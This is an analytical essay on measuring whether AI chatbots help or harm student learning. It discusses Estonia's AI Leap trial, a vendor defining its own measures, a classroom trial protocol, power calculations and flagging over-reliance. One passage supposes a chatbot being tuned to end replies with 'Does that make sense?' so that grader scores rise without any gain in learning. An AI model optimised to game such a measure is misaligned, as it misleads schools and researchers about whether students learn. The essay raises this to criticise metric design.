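OpenAI announced that it was studying the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. They have access to a ChatGPT-based learning app through the national programme AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian). According to *AI Leap*, Apolitical's case study of the programme, when a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for. The case study describes the research as a randomised trial that uses chat logs and standardised tests.

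No results on learning have appeared yet. At the launch, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted that no long-term findings had been published. In the spring, GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reported that Tartu's researchers expected to publish results later in 2026. Slides that the head of AI Leap presented in August, TI-Hüpe (2026), instead schedule interim results for the 2026/27 school year and the main results for 2027/28. They also say that the study includes more than 9,000 students and that about 20,000 have access to the app. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026), an Estonian news report, says that the programme's partners discussed students' motivation and changes to the app when they met in November, but it mentions no trial findings.

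The trial will probably be hard to interpret because early use of the app has been low. By May 2026, 12,417 of the 19,674 invited students had opened an account, and 5,705 (29% of those invited) used the app that month. At that rate, if the app raised its users' test scores by 5 points, the average across all invited students would rise by only about 1.5 points.

The app's logs may also miss the use that matters most, when students turn to other AI tools for direct answers. In a TI-Hüpe survey of 182 students, common complaints were that the app asks too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT is better. Kuulutaja reports that some students prefer a different AI app that gives them the answer straight away.

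OpenAI is taking the suite abroad before the results are in. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* describes deployments that begin as research partnerships using the suite, and lists Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan and Jordan among the programme's members. It is reasonable to use an unproven measure in research, since that is how researchers find out whether it works. It would be premature for a ministry to use the scores to decide whether the chatbot is helping.

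### Should a vendor define the measure?

*OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a post on a Durham University blog, objects that when a company has to invent a new measure to show that its product works, this raises questions about the measure and the company's motives. The timing is a reason for suspicion, because OpenAI called for broader measures after a trial in which exam scores improved in only one subject. But the suite can also include exam scores, and the case for measuring more than one exam is sound regardless of OpenAI's motives.

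A more serious problem is that OpenAI can change both the measure and the thing it measures. The suite includes instructions for adjusting the chatbot, and OpenAI intends to use the suite's results to improve its models. Stanford SCALE's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* reports that findings from the company's wider research network will also feed into its products. Suppose the quality graders reward checks on understanding, and OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT until it ends every reply with "Does that make sense?" Scores would go up even if students just typed "yes". This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

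RM Compare's *Who Gets to Define "Learning" in an AI World?* raises the same concern and warns that "engagement" could come to mean whatever looks active in a log. It proposes an independent check in which experienced judges repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of student work until a ranking emerges. RM Compare sells software for this, so it also has a commercial interest. The check would also have to use work students produced alone, or the judges would partly be ranking ChatGPT's writing.

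The case for involving OpenAI is that nobody else has comparable data. Ammari and colleagues collected complete ChatGPT histories from 36 undergraduates, whereas OpenAI can follow thousands of learners for months, knows which model answered each message and can randomly vary how the chatbot teaches. Other companies also run large tests of their own tutors. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools. The trial measured progress in mathematics, which a teacher can judge without accepting Google's definition of engagement.

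OpenAI could supply the data while outside researchers decide what counts as learning. The researchers could fix the definitions and the main outcome before seeing any results, hold the exam scores themselves and publish whatever they find. The involvement of Tartu and Stanford makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. The researchers could then check whether, among students who started at the same level, those with better chat scores do better on later unassisted tests. If those students don't do better, the chat scores may still describe the conversations well, but schools shouldn't treat them as evidence of learning.

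### A protocol for one course

A teacher who wants to know whether AI is harming one skill in one course needs far less than a national suite. Suppose she teaches the history course for which Ana and Ben wrote their essays.

The first step is to name the skill being tested. "Critical thinking" is too broad to test, but "using two conflicting sources to support or qualify a claim about the causes of a war" is narrow enough to mark. Naming the skill also settles which offloading matters, which in this case includes asking the AI which source to believe but not getting help with spelling.

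In week 1, every student writes a paragraph of this kind under supervision and without AI, as a baseline. The teacher then randomly divides the students into two groups. Any rule for excluding students should depend only on this first paragraph, to avoid the filtering problem in the first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues.

In week 3, both groups practise under supervision for 50 minutes using the same sources, but only one group has a chatbot. Once students have consented, software saves the chat, anything they paste and regular snapshots of the draft.

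The log should distinguish what students wrote from what the software supplied, because a student who clicks a template such as "Ask me to explain my reasoning" has done less planning than one who thinks of the request herself. The learning platform in *From Dialogue to Task* (2026) recorded whether each prompt came from a template or from the student.

The teacher could also design the session to include student decisions that need little interpretation. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students accepted a suggested prompt or wrote their own, judged whether the AI's answer was correct, and could ask further questions. Some of the suggested prompts were too vague, so replacing them was a good sign. The researchers treated these behaviours as indicators of only one part of AI literacy.

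As soon as the session ends, students answer three questions:

- Who first suggested the main claim in your paragraph?
- Which statements did you check against a source?
- What mark would you get for a similar paragraph written without AI?

The teacher can compare the first two answers with the log of the same session, and the third with the student's next mark.

Everyone then writes a new paragraph without AI, and another four weeks later, each time with unfamiliar sources. Contractor and Reyes also used two supervised tests, given a week apart. Markers shouldn't know which group a student was in. The teacher should also choose the four-week test as the main outcome in advance, because with a dozen scores to pick from, she could probably find one that supported whatever she expected.

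The logs help her interpret the test results:

| Result for the AI group | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Lower on both tests, and most students copied the AI's claim | They probably missed the practice |
| Lower on both tests, but few copied | Something other than copying was probably responsible |
| Lower at first, equal after four weeks | Any harm was temporary, or the control group forgot what it had gained |
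| Equal on both tests, though most copied | One session of copying did no detectable harm to this skill |

Only the comparison between the groups is randomised, so the logs can't prove that copying caused a lower mark.

### How many students it takes

A study can easily miss a small effect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, they have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. For two groups of equal size:

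students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

An effect of d = 0.2 is a difference of 3 marks on a test with a standard deviation of 15. To detect it, the teacher would need about 390 students per group. If her course has 120 students, 60 in each group, she can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.5 (7.5 marks) or larger. Finding no significant difference would therefore not rule out a loss that she would care about.

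The baseline reduces the number of students the study needs. If students' first marks correlate at 0.7 with their final ones, adjusting for the first marks removes about half of the unexplained variation (0.7² = 0.49), and 200 students per group are enough. If 15% of them miss the four-week test, she should start with about 235 per group.

Marking would take most of the time. Four hundred students writing three paragraphs each would produce 1,200 paragraphs, which would take 200 hours to mark at ten minutes each. The chats would also need coding. The students in *RelianceScope* produced about five segments each in 20 minutes. At that rate, 200 students with a chatbot would produce about 1,080 segments in 20 minutes, and more in 50. Coding 1,080 segments at two minutes each would take 36 hours, not counting a second round of coding to check agreement.

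Assigning whole classes makes the study much more expensive. A teacher might prefer to do this because students in the same room share tools and answers. But scores within a class tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.1 and each class has 25 students, the number required increases by a factor of:

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

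The number of students needed per group rises from 390 to about 1,330, or more than 50 classes. Few universities teach one course to that many classes. A baseline would reduce the number needed here too, and several universities could run the same protocol together. Alternatively, the teacher could assign students individually and seat the two groups in different rooms.

### Groups and individuals

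Once a university has these scores, someone will want to use them to find the students who over-rely on AI. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 students over-rely on AI, and that a test flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the others (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-rely on AI | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Don't over-rely | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

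Only 40 of the 135 flagged students, or 30%, over-rely on AI. The test wrongly flags just a tenth of the students who don't over-rely, but there are 19 times as many of them as students who do. If 30% of all students over-relied, about 77% of the test's flags would be correct, so a university can't judge how reliable a flag is without knowing how common over-reliance is.

Testing the 135 students again would help if the two tests' errors were independent. The second test would flag 32 of the 40 correctly flagged students and about 10 of the 95 wrongly flagged ones, so about 77% of its flags would again be correct. But a student whom the software flagged for pasting in her own draft from Word will probably do the same next week, and the second test would wrongly flag her again.

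The same imperfect test can still compare groups. If its error rates are the same in both, the share of students it flags depends on the true share in a simple way:

share flagged = 10% + 0.7 × true share

If 5% of one group and 15% of another over-rely on AI, the test flags 13.5% of the first group and 20.5% of the second. The measured gap is 7 points instead of 10, but researchers who know the test's error rates can calculate the true figures without knowing which students it misclassified.

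Individual scores can still be useful for low-stakes follow-up. A teacher could invite all 135 flagged students to discuss their next essay plan, which would take perhaps ten minutes from each of the 95 who were wrongly flagged. A misconduct hearing would do those students far more harm, and the score alone doesn't justify one.

### When scores carry consequences

Students would also behave differently if the scores affected their grades. They could retype the AI's text to avoid the paste counts in England's standards, ask another chatbot to write thoughtful questions for them to put to the first one, or claim on the questionnaire that they check everything. Each tactic would improve their offloading score while the amount of thinking they did stayed the same or fell.

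An unassisted test is harder to game by appearing reflective, because the student has to write the paragraph herself. But if the university rewards improvement, she could deliberately write a poor baseline. If the university ranks courses by the gap between assisted and unassisted marks, teachers also have an incentive to make the assisted assignment harder, which would reduce the gap.

The teacher can reduce these incentives by grading the unassisted work normally and using the logs and questionnaires only for research. A colleague could hold them until she has submitted the grades. In Estonia, according to GovInsider, the law treats students' chats with AI as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the students' explicit consent. Keeping the logs from teachers makes it harder to help a particular student who is struggling, but gives students less reason to change how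 they use AI because they are being logged.

### When the model changes

The chatbot may change before a study ends. Apolitical reports that AI Leap tests its app continuously against 19 criteria from educational psychologists and adjusts it when it falls short. TI-Hüpe plans more flexible behaviour for the app in 2026/27. These changes may help students, but they make terms hard to compare. If requests for full answers fall from 40% to 30% of messages after an update, students may have become more independent or learned that the new version refuses them.

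A randomised comparison is more reliable when the model changes during the study, provided both groups study during the same weeks. The result is an average effect across the versions students used. Researchers should record the date of each change to the model and its instructions. If they control the software, they can also keep a random half of the AI group on the old version for a few more weeks, which separates the effect of the update from the effect of the time of year.

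In studies that use AI to grade chats, scores can also change because the grader changed. Suppose a student's average for planning rises from 60 in March to 66 in June, but the company replaced the grader in May. Researchers could have both graders score the same 200 stored chats. If the new grader's scores are 6 points higher on average, the switch probably accounts for the student's whole improvement. Researchers can avoid the problem by rescoring every chat with one grader at the end, but only if they have kept the chats.

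Using the same version of the chatbot for the whole study would also prevent model changes from affecting the comparison, but after a two-year study, the teacher would have precise results for a model her students had stopped using long before. A comparison between a chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints should stay useful for longer, because researchers can move both groups to each new model on the same day.
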